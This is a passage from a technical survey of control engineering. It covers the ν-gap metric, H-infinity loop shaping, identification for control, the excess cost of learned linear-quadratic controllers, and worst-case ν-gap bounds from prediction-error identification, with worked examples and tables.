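For P1 and P3 = 100/(s+1)², the polynomial h is 2s³ − 3s² + 10,001. It has one root at −16.6 and a complex pair with real part 9.1. The two roots in the right half-plane match the number of poles of P3, so the plants pass. Their chordal distance is zero at zero frequency, where both have a gain of 100. It rises to 0.69 at 10 radians per second, peaks at 0.899 near 19.5, and falls to 0.71 at 50. At the peak, P1 has a gain of 2.6 and P3 a gain of 0.26, and their phases differ by 86 degrees.

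With unit feedback, the forbidden point is −1 at every frequency. The loop around P1 has a margin of 0.707, whose arcsine is 45 degrees. The arcsine of the ν-gap from P1 to P2 is 1.15 degrees, so the loop around P2 has a margin of at least sin 43.85°, or 0.693. The arcsine of the ν-gap from P1 to P3 is 64 degrees, which exceeds 45, so no margin is guaranteed for P3.

| Plant | ν-gap from P1 | Guaranteed margin | Actual margin |
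|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | – | 0.707 |
| P2 | 0.020 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| P3 | 0.899 | none | 0.0995 |

Engineers more often describe a loop by its gain margin, the factor by which the loop gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, and its phase margin, the extra lag it can tolerate. Bernharsson and Åström give lower bounds of (1+b)/(1−b) for the gain margin and 2 arcsin b for the phase margin. When b is 0.707, the gain margin is at least 5.8 and the phase margin is at least 90 degrees. For P3 the bounds are 1.22 and 11.4 degrees. The phase bound is almost exact, since P3's actual phase margin is 11.5 degrees.

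JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.888 for the textbook pair that differs by two fast lags, compared with 0.02 for 100/(s+1) and the unstable 100/(s−1).

### Weights

Comparing plants by these numbers assumes that the controller's gain will be near 1. If the gain will be about K, the designer multiplies both plants by K before computing the ν-gap, which leaves the rest of the controller with a gain near 1.

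Take K/(s+1) and K/s, the plant and model from Gevers's example with the controller's gain moved into them. They pass the root test for every positive K. Their chordal distance is largest at zero frequency, where the first has a gain of K and the second is at the top of the sphere, and the ν-gap is

δν = 1/√(1 + K²).

The weighted ν-gap is 0.995 for K = 0.1, 0.71 for K = 1 and 0.01 for K = 100. These values agree with the closed loops, which were interchangeable at K = 100 but not at K = 1. Without the weight, the ν-gap between 1/(s+1) and 1/s is 0.71 whatever controller the engineer plans to use.

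A weight can even reverse a ranking:

| Weight on all three plants | ν-gap of P1 and P2 | ν-gap of P1 and P3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.899 |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.639 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.200 |

With a weight of 0.01, P3 is the better model of P1. This is correct for a controller with that gain, as the closed loops showed. But a change of units can also reverse the ranking, because recording the outputs in units 100 times as large divides all three plants by 100.

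### Loop shaping

A constant weight describes a controller with the same gain at all frequencies, but control objectives change with frequency. The loop needs high gain at low frequencies to suppress disturbances and follow the reference, and low gain at high frequencies, where sensor noise dominates and the model is least reliable. Glover and McFarlane's H-infinity loop shaping method builds these requirements into the weights. Bernhardsson and Åström describe it in four steps.

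1. Choose a weight W1 at the plant's input and a weight W2 at its output, so that the shaped plant Ps = W2PW1 has the gain that the engineer wants the loop to have at each frequency.
2. Compute b_opt(Ps). If it is below 0.25, go back and change the weights.
3. Design a controller K∞ for the shaped plant with a margin close to b_opt.
4. Use K = W1K∞W2 on the real plant.

The second step can reveal an impossible objective before anyone designs a controller. A margin of 0.25 guarantees a gain margin of only 1.67 and a phase margin of 29 degrees. When b_opt is below 0.25, usually no robust loop can have the desired gain, for example because that gain falls too steeply near a gain of 1 or stays high near an unstable zero.

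The engineer shapes only gains in the first step and can ignore phase, because the third step ensures stability. However, K∞ changes the loop shape somewhat. Bernhardsson and Åström give bounds on this change for a single-input plant. With a margin of 0.25, K∞ lowers the loop gain by at most a factor of about 3.9 where the shaped plant's gain is very high, and raises it by at most the same factor where that gain is very low. With a margin of 0.5, the factor is 1.7. They caution that a plant with several inputs and outputs needs a further check, because the order of the matrices matters and the resulting loop is not quite the one the engineer shaped.

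Their example is the vertical motion of an aircraft, with three inputs and three outputs and a target bandwidth of 10 radians per second. They began with a proportional-integral controller in each channel, 8(1 + 5/s), and then raised the gain in the plant's weakest direction. The finished loop met the specification set by the weights. It responded smoothly to steps, with a time constant of about 0.1 seconds and little interaction between the outputs. But the specification was probably too ambitious. It required the aircraft to move a metre in a tenth of a second, which took very large control signals.

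The guarantees of the ν-gap also hold for shaped plants if one replaces P by W2PW1, as MathWorks does, and adjusts the controller to match. An engineer can then compute the ν-gap between the shaped model and a shaped alternative, and compare it with the margin that K∞ achieves. *Quantifying uncertainty and robust performance using the v-gap metric* (Cantoni and Vinnicombe, 1999) uses the ν-gap earlier in the process, to help choose weights that reflect how much robustness the loop needs. *Uncertainty and feedback* (Vinnicombe, 2001) treats loop shaping and the ν-gap as one theory.

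### Objections to the metric

The ν-gap cannot exceed 1, and values near 1 carry little information. For every ε up to 2, the plant 1/(s+1) + ε/(s−1) is at distance 1 from 1/(s+1), so an engineer can't tell from the ν-gap whether a change to the model is an improvement. In practice, the useful range ends below 1, because no controller has a margin above b_opt. For P1, b_opt is 0.711, so a ν-gap of 0.75 from P1 covers no controllers, just like a ν-gap of 1.

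As with the gap, a large ν-gap does not show that two plants need different controllers. The theorem shows only that some controller with a given margin fails, and the engineer may never want to use that controller. Christen gives a pair of plants with a ν-gap of 0.98 on which unit feedback has the same margin, about 0.71. The plants differ mainly at very low frequencies, where one has a gain of 10 and the other a gain far below 1. Their responses there are nearly the full width of the sphere apart, but neither comes near −1. The frequency-by-frequency test does not help, because it also ignores the direction in which the plant has moved. In the textbook pair with a ν-gap of 0.888, reducing the controller's gain from 1 to 0.2 is enough to give the plant with the fast lags a phase margin of 47 degrees and a gain margin above 4, according to JuliaControl.

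This caution comes from considering the worst case over all frequencies and all controllers with a given margin. Nyström (2024), in *Understanding Probabilistic Uncertainty Using ν-Gap*, points out that the guarantees use only a bound on the distance, not anything else the engineer knows, such as which plants inside the bound are likely. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) addresses the same issue for the older gap metric and certifies a controller's performance with a stated probability. Whether such a certificate is an acceptable substitute for a worst-case guarantee depends on what happens in the remaining cases, and for an aircraft the engineer may need to know the worst case.

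Christen's most serious objection concerns the weights. His example is a plant with two inputs and two outputs whose gain in one direction is 68 times its gain in another. The error is 10 percent in each output, in opposite directions. Without weights, the ν-gap between the plant with this error and the plant without it is 0.07. Christen then used two existing controllers as weights. The first inverts the plant and performs badly with the error, while the second avoids the inversion and performs well.

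| Controller used as weight | ν-gap, weight at the input | ν-gap, weight at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Inverts the plant | 0.053 | 0.91 |
| Avoids inversion | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The bad controller has the smallest distance. When the inverting controller is at the input, it and the plant form two separate, harmless loops, which an output error of 10 percent hardly disturbs. When the controller is at the output, the error falls between the plant and its inverse and spoils the cancellation. Both values for the good controller are so high that an engineer would give up on a design that works.

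The trouble comes partly from using the whole controller as a weight. Christen notes that this leaves unit feedback as the remaining controller, so the margin no longer measures two of the four transfer functions round the loop, P/(1+PC) and C/(1+PC). Loop shaping uses simpler weights and leaves K∞ to be designed. Still, the example shows that a weighted ν-gap can depend more on the weights than on the plants, and Sala, who is much more favourable to the metric, agrees that it usually needs weights to be meaningful in an application. In his acknowledgements, Christen says that two colleagues who discussed the paper with him, Papageorgiou and Genç, do not share his opinion of the ν-gap.

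His alternative is to choose weights that express the objective, design one H-infinity controller for the nominal model, and compute that controller's closed-loop performance on every other model. In his example, the performance measure should stay at or below 1. The inverting controller went from 0.75 on the nominal model to 3.30 on the model with the error, while the other controller went from 0.998 to 1.01. This test separates the good controller from the bad one, which the ν-gap did not. But the result holds only for one controller and others very similar to it, so an engineer who changes the weights substantially must test every model again.

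## Closed-loop error as the criterion for identifying a model, 1986 to 1999

Christen's alternative to the ν-gap computes one controller's performance on every candidate model. It belongs to a line of work older than the ν-gap. In 1986 Gevers and Ljung looked for the experiment that would lead to the best controller, which may not be the one that yields the most accurate model. Gevers counts this among the early attempts to design identification for control. Researchers in this line of work fix a performance measure and judge a model by the one controller it leads to, whereas the gap metrics cover a whole class of controllers.

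### Performance degradation

Let J(G, C) be the cost of running the controller C on the system G, for example the average squared output plus the average squared input. Write G0 for the plant, Ĝ for the model, Ĉ for the controller that minimises the cost on the model, and Copt for the controller that minimises it on the plant. The performance degradation is

J_deg = J(G0, Ĉ) − J(G0, Copt).

It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the model leads to the right controller, however wrong the model is in other ways.

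Take the plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), where a and b are both 1 and w is random noise with variance 1, and let the cost be the average of x² + u². The controller u = −Kx then costs (1+K²)/(2K−K²). The best gain is K = 0.618, which costs 1.618. An engineer who does not know a and b has to compute K from estimates:

| Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Gain K | Performance degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
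| 1.1 | 1 | 0.703 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.591 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.608 | 0.0003 |

The model with the largest errors gives the best controller, because the effects of its errors in a and b on K almost cancel.

Noise in the data makes the identified model random, so Gevers and Ljung looked for the experiment that minimises the expected value of J_deg. Gevers points out that the best experiment depends on the plant, which is unknown. Gevers and Ljung also assumed that some choice of parameters makes the model match the plant exactly. If the model is too simple for that, some error remains however much data the engineer collects.

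### The error between the designed and achieved loops

In the early 1990s, several research groups turned to these simple models and compared the designed loop with the achieved loop. Both loops contain the same controller C, so their responses to the reference differ by

G0C/(1+G0C) − ĜC/(1+ĜC).

Over a common denominator, the numerator is G0C(1+ĜC) − ĜC(1+G0C). The products of G0 and Ĝ cancel and leave (G0 − Ĝ)C. With the sensitivity functions S0 = 1/(1+G0C) and Ŝ = 1/(1+ĜC), the difference becomes

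(G0 − Ĝ) C S0 Ŝ.

Feedback weights the open-loop error G0 − Ĝ by C S0 Ŝ. Where the loop gain is high, the sensitivities S0 and Ŝ are each roughly 1 divided by the loop gain, so the weight is small. At very high frequencies both sensitivities are close to 1, but the plant usually responds so weakly that the open-loop error is small. Near the frequency where the loop gain falls to 1, the sensitivities can exceed 1 and the plant still responds, so the model has to be accurate there.

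The table shows the effect for the plant P1 = 100/(2s+1), the model P3 = 100/(s+1)² and C = 1.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Open-loop error | Weight | Closed-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The open-loop error is more than four times as large at 1 radian per second as at 10, but the weight is less than 1/2,000 as large.

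An engineer can build most of this weight into an ordinary least-squares fit by leaving the controller running during the experiment. Gevers shows that, without noise and with plenty of data, the fitted model then minimises

∫ |G0 − Ĝ|² |C S0|² |D|² Φr dω,

where Φr is the power of the reference signal at each frequency and D is a filter that the engineer applies to the prediction errors. The experiment supplies the factor C S0 automatically, even though S0 depends on the unknown plant. If the engineer also chooses D so that |D|²Φr equals |Ŝ|², the integral is the total squared closed-loop error. Many process engineers had believed that they had to switch off the controller to get valid data, and Gevers recalls that they were glad to hear otherwise.

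A small closed-loop error also limits the cost on the plant. Let the cost be the norm of T(G,C), the matrix of the four transfer functions round the loop. By the triangle inequality,

‖T(G0,C)‖ ≤ ‖T(Ĝ,C)‖ + ‖T(G0,C) − T(Ĝ,C)‖,

so the achieved cost is at most the designed cost plus the closed-loop error. With P1 as the model and C = 1, the designed cost is 1.41. If the plant is P2 = 100/(2s−1), the error is 0.04, so the achieved cost is at most 1.45, and it is in fact 1.43. If the plant is P3, the error is 9.8. The achieved cost is then at most 11.2 and, by the same inequality with the terms rearranged, at least 8.4. It is about 10.

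The engineer needs C in the experiment and Ŝ in the filter D to weight the fit correctly. But both come from the model, which does not exist until after the experiment, so the criterion is circular.

The research groups therefore alternated between fitting a model to data from the current loop and designing a new controller from that model, which they ran in the next experiment. Gevers warns that these iterations need not converge to the best achievable performance, or even to a stable loop.

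A possible reason, based on the triangle inequality, is that a new model reduces the closed-loop error for the old controller but changes the designed cost, while a new controller reduces the designed cost but changes the error. Still, industry adopted the method quickly, and most of the improvement usually came after the first closed-loop experiment. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes an industrial mill whose engineers tried a second controller, intended to make the loop faster, and rejected it. The data from that trial were more informative than the earlier data, and the model fitted to them led to a third controller that rejected disturbances quickly and cut the mill's energy use.

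### How closed-loop error relates to the ν-gap

For plants with one input and one output, an exact formula connects the closed-loop error to the chordal distance κ, from which the ν-gap is built. At a single frequency, T is a column times a row:

T(P,C) = 1/(1+PC) × [1 ; P] [1, C].

The row is the same for both plants, so only the columns need subtracting. Their first entries differ by

1/(1+P1C) − 1/(1+P2C) = −C(P1 − P2)/((1+P1C)(1+P2C)),

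and their second entries by

P1/(1+P1C) − P2/(1+P2C) = (P1 − P2)/((1+P1C)(1+P2C)).

Hence

T(P1,C) − T(P2,C) = (P1 − P2)/((1+P1C)(1+P2C)) × [−C ; 1] [1, C].

The norm of a column times a row is the product of their lengths. Here both lengths are √(1+|C|²), so

‖T(P1,C) − T(P2,C)‖ = |P1 − P2| (1+|C|²) / (|1+P1C| |1+P2C|).

Now let ρ be the stability margin at this frequency, 1/‖T(P,C)‖. The same rule gives

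ρ = |1+PC| / √((1+|P|²)(1+|C|²)).

Divide κ(P1,P2) = |P1−P2|/√((1+|P1|²)(1+|P2|²)) by ρ1ρ2. The square roots that contain P1 and P2 cancel, and what remains is the norm above:

‖T(P1,C) − T(P2,C)‖ = κ(P1,P2) / (ρ1ρ2).

With C = 1, the plants P1 and P2 have κ = 0.020 at zero frequency and margins of 0.714 and 0.700, so the error is 0.04. At 10 radians per second, P1 and P3 have κ = 0.690 and margins of 0.714 and 0.0996, so the error is 9.7. This is twice the difference between their responses to the reference, which is 4.85, because with C = 1 all four entries of the matrix differ by the same amount.

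The chordal distance κ is therefore the part of the closed-loop error that does not depend on the controller. An engineer can compute it between two candidate models before designing a controller, which partly avoids the circularity. The controller affects the error only through the two margins, and since neither margin can exceed 1, no controller can make the error smaller than κ. If the plants pass the winding-number test and C stabilises both, the largest error over all frequencies lies between the ν-gap and the ν-gap divided by the product of the two stability margins.

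In one of Christen's objections, the ν-gap was a poor guide to the stability of two closed loops, but it was also a fair guide to their performance. His two plants have a ν-gap of 0.98 and the same margin under unit feedback, but by the formula their closed loops must differ by at least 0.98 at some frequency. The plant with a gain of 10 at low frequencies follows a slow reference to within about a tenth, while the other hardly follows it at all.

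The formula only compares frequency responses, so it can give a finite error for an unstable loop. With C = 0.005, the loop around P2 has a pole at +0.25, but the computed difference from the loop around P1 never exceeds 267. An engineer who uses closed-loop error as a criterion must check stability separately.

### Small errors and the curvature of the cost

Machine-learning researchers later studied performance degradation again, calling it excess cost or the suboptimality gap, and asked how fast it shrinks as data accumulate. They mostly studied linear-quadratic control, in which the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic in its state and input, as in the example with a and b. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) analysed certainty equivalence, the practice of designing the controller as if the estimated model were exact. They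 proved that if the errors in the model's matrices are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε².

The excess cost grows with the square of the model error because a small error changes the gain in proportion, and a small change from the best gain has no first-order effect on the cost. In the example, overestimating a by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 raises the cost by 0.005, 0.021 and 0.084, so each doubling of the error roughly quadruples the excess cost. Parameter errors typically shrink like 1/√N with N samples, so the excess cost shrinks like 1/N.

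This holds only near the true plant. If the estimate of a in the example exceeds about 2.35, the gain exceeds 2 and the achieved loop is unstable. Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier robust controller by Dean and colleagues, which has a guaranteed excess cost proportional to ε. The robust controller is worse when the model is good, but its guarantee covers much larger errors, so an engineer with little data might reasonably prefer it.

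A bound in terms of ε treats all parameter errors alike, although the example shows that they matter very differently. A second-order expansion of the cost separates them:

J_deg ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ),

where θ contains the plant's parameters, θ̂ their estimates, and H the second derivatives of the achieved cost with respect to the estimates. H therefore measures the curvature of the cost. For the example, the expansion gives about 2.1(Δa − Δb/3)², where Δa and Δb are the errors in a and b. An error in a costs nine times as much as an equal error in b, and errors in the ratio 1 to 3 cost almost nothing.

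Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, used this curvature for nonlinear plants, and Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, extended the result to models that are also nonlinear in their parameters. The error in the estimates depends on the Fisher information FI, which measures how strongly the data from one experiment depend on each parameter, relative to the noise. After N experiments, the expected excess cost is about

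½ tr(H FI⁻¹)/N,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the quantity that Gevers and Ljung wanted to minimise in 1986, now with bounds for finite amounts of data. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) gives one such bound for linear plants with random inputs: 4 tr(H FI⁻¹)/N, plus a term of the same order that grows with the required confidence and a term that shrinks faster.

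The best experiment still depends on the unknown plant. The 2024 algorithm by Lee and colleagues therefore makes a rough estimate of the plant, computes the experiment that would be best if that estimate were true, and then refits the model. They tested it on a simulated plant with disturbing forces centred on four points, (±5, 0) and (0, ±5). The task was to hold the state at (5.5, 0), for which only the force centred at (5, 0) matters. Their experiment concentrated on that point, whereas one designed to estimate all the parameters well visited all four. Averaged over 100 runs, their algorithm had a lower excess cost than that design or random inputs, whatever the amount of data.

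In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound for linear-quadratic control with noisy, partial measurements of the state. Given enough data, any method of turning the data into a linear controller has an expected excess cost of at least ¼ tr(H FI⁻¹)/N on some plant near the true one. Certainty equivalence comes within a factor of two of this bound, so no other method can do much better in the long run.

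The bound can still be very large. In one example, a number σ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on control. As σ shrinks, the lowest possible cost approaches a constant, but H grows like 2048σ^(−3/2), while a fixed experiment yields a roughly constant amount of information. Dividing σ by 100 therefore multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by about 1,000. Less sensor noise and a smaller penalty on control make this controller harder to learn because they lead to an aggressive design that is close to instability.

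Curvature also shows when data from a good controller are enough to improve it. In the example, the best gain of 0.618 gives the loop x(t+1) = 0.382x(t) + w(t). A plant with a = 1.618 and b = 2 gives the same loop under that gain, so data from the loop cannot be used to distinguish the two plants, however much is collected. But the best gain for the second plant is 0.698, which raises the cost by 0.018 when applied to the first plant.

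*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) showed that such hidden errors determine how fast a controller can learn while it operates. For plants close to a known model, the total extra cost over T steps can grow as slowly as log T if every error that is invisible under the best controller leaves the best gain unchanged. Otherwise it must grow like √T. For a million steps, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, though each is multiplied by its own constant.

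The cost function can remove the problem. In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) studied costs that leave some or all inputs unpenalised. If the example's cost is x² alone, the best gain is a/b. The plants that look identical under this gain all have the same ratio a/b, so they share the same best gain and the engineer doesn't need to tell them apart. For control problems with this property, Vignola and colleagues proved that certainty equivalence with a short initial experiment keeps the total extra cost within a constant times (log T)².

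These results all assume, as Gevers and Ljung did, that the model can match the plant exactly. In another example, Lee and colleagues break this assumption by fixing one input gain at 1+ε when its true value is 1, and they estimate the other from data. The estimate converges to the right value, but an excess cost proportional to ε²H remains however much data is collected. *Smart Predict-Then-Control* (2025) puts the controller into the fitting criterion. For each candidate model, the method computes the inputs that are optimal for that model and scores them on an auxiliary model, correcting for the bias of scoring inputs on the model that produced them. The fit accounts for the circularity because the inputs change whenever the candidate changes. But the criterion is a heuristic, and a low score does not guarantee a low cost on the plant.

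## From one model to a set of models, 1999 to 2006

Computing the ν-gap between a model and the plant requires the plant's exact frequency response, but the engineer has only noisy data, which many models fit almost equally well. In the late 1990s, Gevers, Bombois and colleagues therefore replaced the unknown plant with the set of all plants that are plausible given the data, and measured the ν-gap from the model to the farthest plant in that set.

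Before then, robust control and identification were of little use to each other. As Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002) recall in *Model validation for control and controller validation in a prediction error identification*, robustness theory in the 1980s worked with sets of plants described by frequency-domain error bounds, while prediction-error identification, the standard way to fit a model, gave parameter variances and statistical tests. Some researchers developed identification methods that produced the error bounds directly, but these methods needed prior assumptions about the plant and the noise that are hard to check, and they typically gave sets that were too large. Gevers and colleagues kept prediction-error identification and adapted the robustness theory to it.

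### From data to a set of plants

Their simulations use a plant with one input and one output, sampled at regular intervals:

y(t) = 1.4 y(t−1) − 0.45 y(t−2) + u(t−1) + 0.25 u(t−2) + e(t),

where e is random noise with variance 1. The engineer knows the form of the equation but not its four coefficients, which make up the parameter vector θ. For each candidate θ, one can predict every output from the earlier inputs and outputs. The estimate θ̂ is the candidate with the smallest average squared prediction error.

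A repeat of the experiment would bring different noise and a different θ̂. With many samples, the estimation error is approximately normal, and the engineer can estimate its covariance matrix Σ from the same data. With probability 95 percent, the true parameters then lie in the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) < 9.49,

because a chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom stays below 9.49 with that probability. Each θ in the ellipsoid gives one transfer function, and together these form the set of plants D.

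The 95 percent figure holds only if the equation has enough terms to describe the plant. The model Ĝ used for control design can be simpler, so an engineer can fit a full equation to obtain D and then design the controller from a low-order approximation.

The size and shape of D depend on the experiment. With N samples and n the order of the model, the variance of the estimated frequency response at frequency ω is roughly

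(n/N) × Φv(ω)/Φu(ω),

where Φv and Φu are the power of the noise and of the input at that frequency. In a closed-loop experiment, only the part of the input that comes from the reference signal counts in Φu.

### The worst-case ν-gap

The worst-case chordal distance κWC(ω) is the largest chordal distance at frequency ω between Ĝ and any plant in D. The worst-case ν-gap δWC is the largest ν-gap between Ĝ and any plant in D. If at least one plant in D passes the winding-number test with Ĝ, δWC is the largest value of κWC over all frequencies.

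Suppose an engineer estimates an amplifier's gain as 1 with a standard error of 0.1. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.804 to 1.196, and the worst-case distance, 0.11, occurs at the lower end. Since the chordal distance is most sensitive to relative errors at gains near 1, an experiment meant for control design should be most precise there, unless the engineer uses weights.

Vinnicombe's two stability tests carry over to the set. Let C be a controller that stabilises Ĝ.

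- If b(Ĝ,C) > δWC, then C stabilises every plant in D.
- If δWC < 1 and κWC(ω) < κ(Ĝ, −1/C) at every frequency ω, then C stabilises every plant in D.

In either case, C stabilises the true plant with at least 95 percent probability. As with a single plant, more controllers pass the second test.

D contains infinitely many plants, so one cannot find κWC by trying them all. But the numerator and denominator of each plant's transfer function are linear in θ. If x is the model's response at ω and the plant's is n(θ)/d(θ), the squared chordal distance is at most γ when

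f(θ) = |n(θ) − x d(θ)|² − γ(1 + |x|²)(|n(θ)|² + |d(θ)|²) ≤ 0.

This inequality is quadratic in θ and can be written as f(θ) ≤ 0. The condition for θ to lie in the ellipsoid is also quadratic and can be written as g(θ) ≤ 0. The first inequality holds throughout the ellipsoid exactly when some number τ ≥ 0 makes f(θ) − τg(θ) ≤ 0 for all θ. This is equivalent to requiring that a symmetric matrix of coefficients, which depends linearly on γ and τ, have no positive eigenvalues. That requirement is a linear matrix inequality, and standard software finds the smallest γ that satisfies it. The square root of that γ is κWC(ω). The engineer repeats the calculation on a grid of frequencies fine enough not to miss a narrow peak.

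### Two experiments on the same plant

Gevers and colleagues tested this on the plant above with the model

y(t) = 1.4237 y(t−1) − 0.4835 y(t−2) + 1.0141 u(t−1) + 0.2397 u(t−2).

The true ν-gap between the two is 0.0163. They simulated one experiment without a controller, using an input of variance 0.2, and one with the controller C = 1 and a reference signal of variance 10. Each gave 1,000 samples, and the output variances were similar, at 23.4 and 26.9. They then asked whether the data could show that a gain of 1.5, which has a margin of 0.0461 on the model, was safe.

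| Data | Worst-case ν-gap | Single-number test | Frequency-by-frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.2604 | fails | fails |
| Closed loop | 0.0572 | fails | passes |

The controller's margin of 0.0461 exceeds the true ν-gap of 0.0163, so anyone who knew the true gap could have approved the controller. With the closed-loop data, the single-number test narrowly rejects the controller's gain of 1.5, since it passes only gains between about 0.01 and 1.40. The second test approves it because its margin is smallest near 1.6 radians per sample, where the worst-case distance is below 0.0461. With the open-loop data, the single-number test rejects every constant gain, because none has a margin above about 0.22 on this model.

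The closed-loop experiment did better largely because its input was much stronger, with a total variance of about 37, compared with 0.2 in the open-loop experiment. The plant has a gain of 25 at zero frequency, so without a controller even a weak input moves the output a lot. Feedback suppresses the slow movements and allows more input power at other frequencies. Near 1.6 radians per sample, the reference put almost 400 times as much power into the plant's input as the open-loop experiment did. At zero frequency it put in less than a tenth as much, but precision matters little there because the gain is so high. The comparison is therefore fair if the limit is on how far the output may move, as it often is in a running factory. If the limit is on the input, the result could be different.

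### Validating one controller exactly

Both tests can reject a controller that stabilises every plant in the set D. In *Model Validation for Robust Control and Controller Validation in a Prediction Error*, Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2000) therefore recommend them mainly for comparing experiments, and use an exact test to validate a given controller.

A loop reaches the border of instability when 1 + GC = 0 at some frequency. Multiplied by the denominators, this equation is linear in θ. One can rescale θ − θ̂ to a vector φ, so that the ellipsoid becomes the ball |φ| < 1, and write the equation as

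1 + Mφ = 0,

where M is a row of complex numbers that depends on the controller and the frequency. Since φ is real, its product with the imaginary part of M must be zero and its product with the real part must be −1. The shortest such φ has length 1/μ, where μ is the length of the part of Re M that is perpendicular to Im M. If C stabilises the plant at the centre of D, it stabilises all of D exactly when μ is at most 1 at every frequency. A related linear matrix inequality gives the worst performance of C over the set.

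Gevers describes a companion experiment that asks for the largest safe gain. With a constant gain C, the product of the true plant's closed-loop poles is 0.45 + 0.25C, which reaches 1 at C = 2.2, where the loop becomes unstable. An engineer who has only estimates of these two coefficients must stay 3.08 standard errors (the square root of 9.49) away from this limit. The usable gain therefore depends on how precisely the data determine this one combination of coefficients.

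The simulation ran each experiment 100 times with 1,000 samples per run. The open-loop input had variance 1 and the closed-loop reference had variance 18.38, which made the output variances equal. In each run, the estimate was the largest gain that stabilised every plant in the 95 percent set.

| Data | Average largest safe gain | Variance over the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 1.36 | 0.12 |
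| Closed loop | 2.04 | 0.02 |

The closed-loop data thus allowed 93 percent of the true limit on average, and the open-loop data 62 percent.

### Designing the experiment

Every controller that passes the single-number test for one experiment also passes it for any experiment with a smaller worst-case ν-gap (δWC), and more controllers may pass. Gevers and colleagues therefore advise choosing the experiment with the smallest δWC. Before designing a controller, the engineer should also check that δWC is well below b_opt, the largest margin any controller achieves on the model. Otherwise few controllers can pass, and a new experiment may be a better use of time. Replacing the centre of D with a simpler model raises δWC by at most the ν-gap between the two models.

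For stable plants identified without a controller, Hildebrand and Gevers (2003) computed the input of a given energy that minimizes the worst-case ν-gap. The input's power spectrum affects the ellipsoid only through a few weighted averages, one for each coefficient in the equation, so the search is over these averages rather than the whole spectrum. A linear matrix inequality describes which averages are possible. A sum of finitely many sine waves can always achieve the optimum.

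They also tried a simpler criterion that keeps only the leading term of the worst-case ν-gap. It divides the uncertainty of the frequency response by 1 + |G|² at each frequency and minimises the peak. When the ellipsoid is small, the worst-case ν-gap is proportional to the ellipsoid's size, so the gap falls as 1/√N with N samples.

Both criteria depend on the true plant, as in the earlier work on performance degradation. Hildebrand and Gevers therefore began each simulation run with 1,000 samples of white noise, a random input with equal power at all frequencies, and used the resulting estimate to design the input for another 1,000 samples. They compared this approach with two classical designs, one that minimises the ellipsoid's volume and one that minimises its longest axis.

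| Input | Mean worst-case ν-gap over 500 runs |
|---|---|
| White noise | 0.1345 |
| Smallest volume | 0.1434 |
| Shortest longest axis | 0.1055 |
| Smallest worst-case ν-gap | 0.0937 |
| Smallest leading term | 0.0927 |

The input that minimized the volume of the parameter uncertainty region did worse than white noise, so knowing the parameters more precisely overall does not necessarily help control. The input designed with the simpler criterion did slightly better than the one designed with the exact criterion, even though the table scores both by the exact criterion. Hildebrand and Gevers explain that the simpler criterion is less sensitive to errors in the preliminary estimate.

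The saving is smaller than it appears in the table, because designing the inputs also required the preliminary experiment. By the 1/√N rule, 2,000 samples of white noise would give a worst-case ν-gap of about 0.095, almost the same as with the designed inputs. The design is worthwhile if the engineer already has a rough model or pools the data from both experiments. Hildebrand later said that input design that allows for errors in the preliminary estimate was still at an early stage.

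Gevers also reports that researchers shifted from minimising the uncertainty for a fixed budget to looking for the cheapest experiment that makes D just small enough for the required controller. This aim is attractive because people in the field often put model development at 75 percent of the cost of an advanced control project.

### Testing a model against closed-loop data

The worst-case ν-gap is an upper bound on the distance to the plant and is useful when small. One can also look for a lower bound, since a large one shows that the model is inadequate.

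Steele and Vinnicombe (2001), in *Closed-loop time-domain model validation in the nu-gap metric*, asked whether any system within a given ν-gap of the model could have produced the recorded inputs and outputs, given limits on the noise. If none could, the data invalidate the model at that distance. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper gives linear matrix inequalities that are sufficient for the model to be consistent with the data, and others that test exactly for invalidation under a special class of noise.

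Date and Cantoni (2004), in *On validating closed-loop behaviour from noisy frequency response measurements*, used the loop's response measured at a set of frequencies. They assumed bounds on the noise in each measurement and on how slowly the loop's impulse response may decay. They then looked for the plant nearest to the model among all those consistent with the data and these bounds, measuring distance by the largest chordal distance at the test frequencies. The true plant is one of these candidates, so it is at least this far from the model.

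In their example, the model is 2(s−1)/(s²−0.4s+2) and the plant is (2.1s−2)/(s²−0.5s+1.1). They simulated measurements at 25 frequencies with 10 percent noise. The estimated chordal distance between model and plant was above 0.14 at low frequencies, while the true distance at zero frequency is 0.28. No controller can make the closed-loop error smaller than this distance. So for any controller that stabilises both, the designed and achieved loops must differ by at least 0.14 at low frequencies, which could matter if the plant has to follow a slow reference accurately.

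A low estimate means little, because the method attributes as much of the mismatch as it can to noise. The search also alternates between adjusting the noise and adjusting the fit, and can stop before it finds the nearest plant. The estimate may then be too high, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

### A distance for each kind of model error

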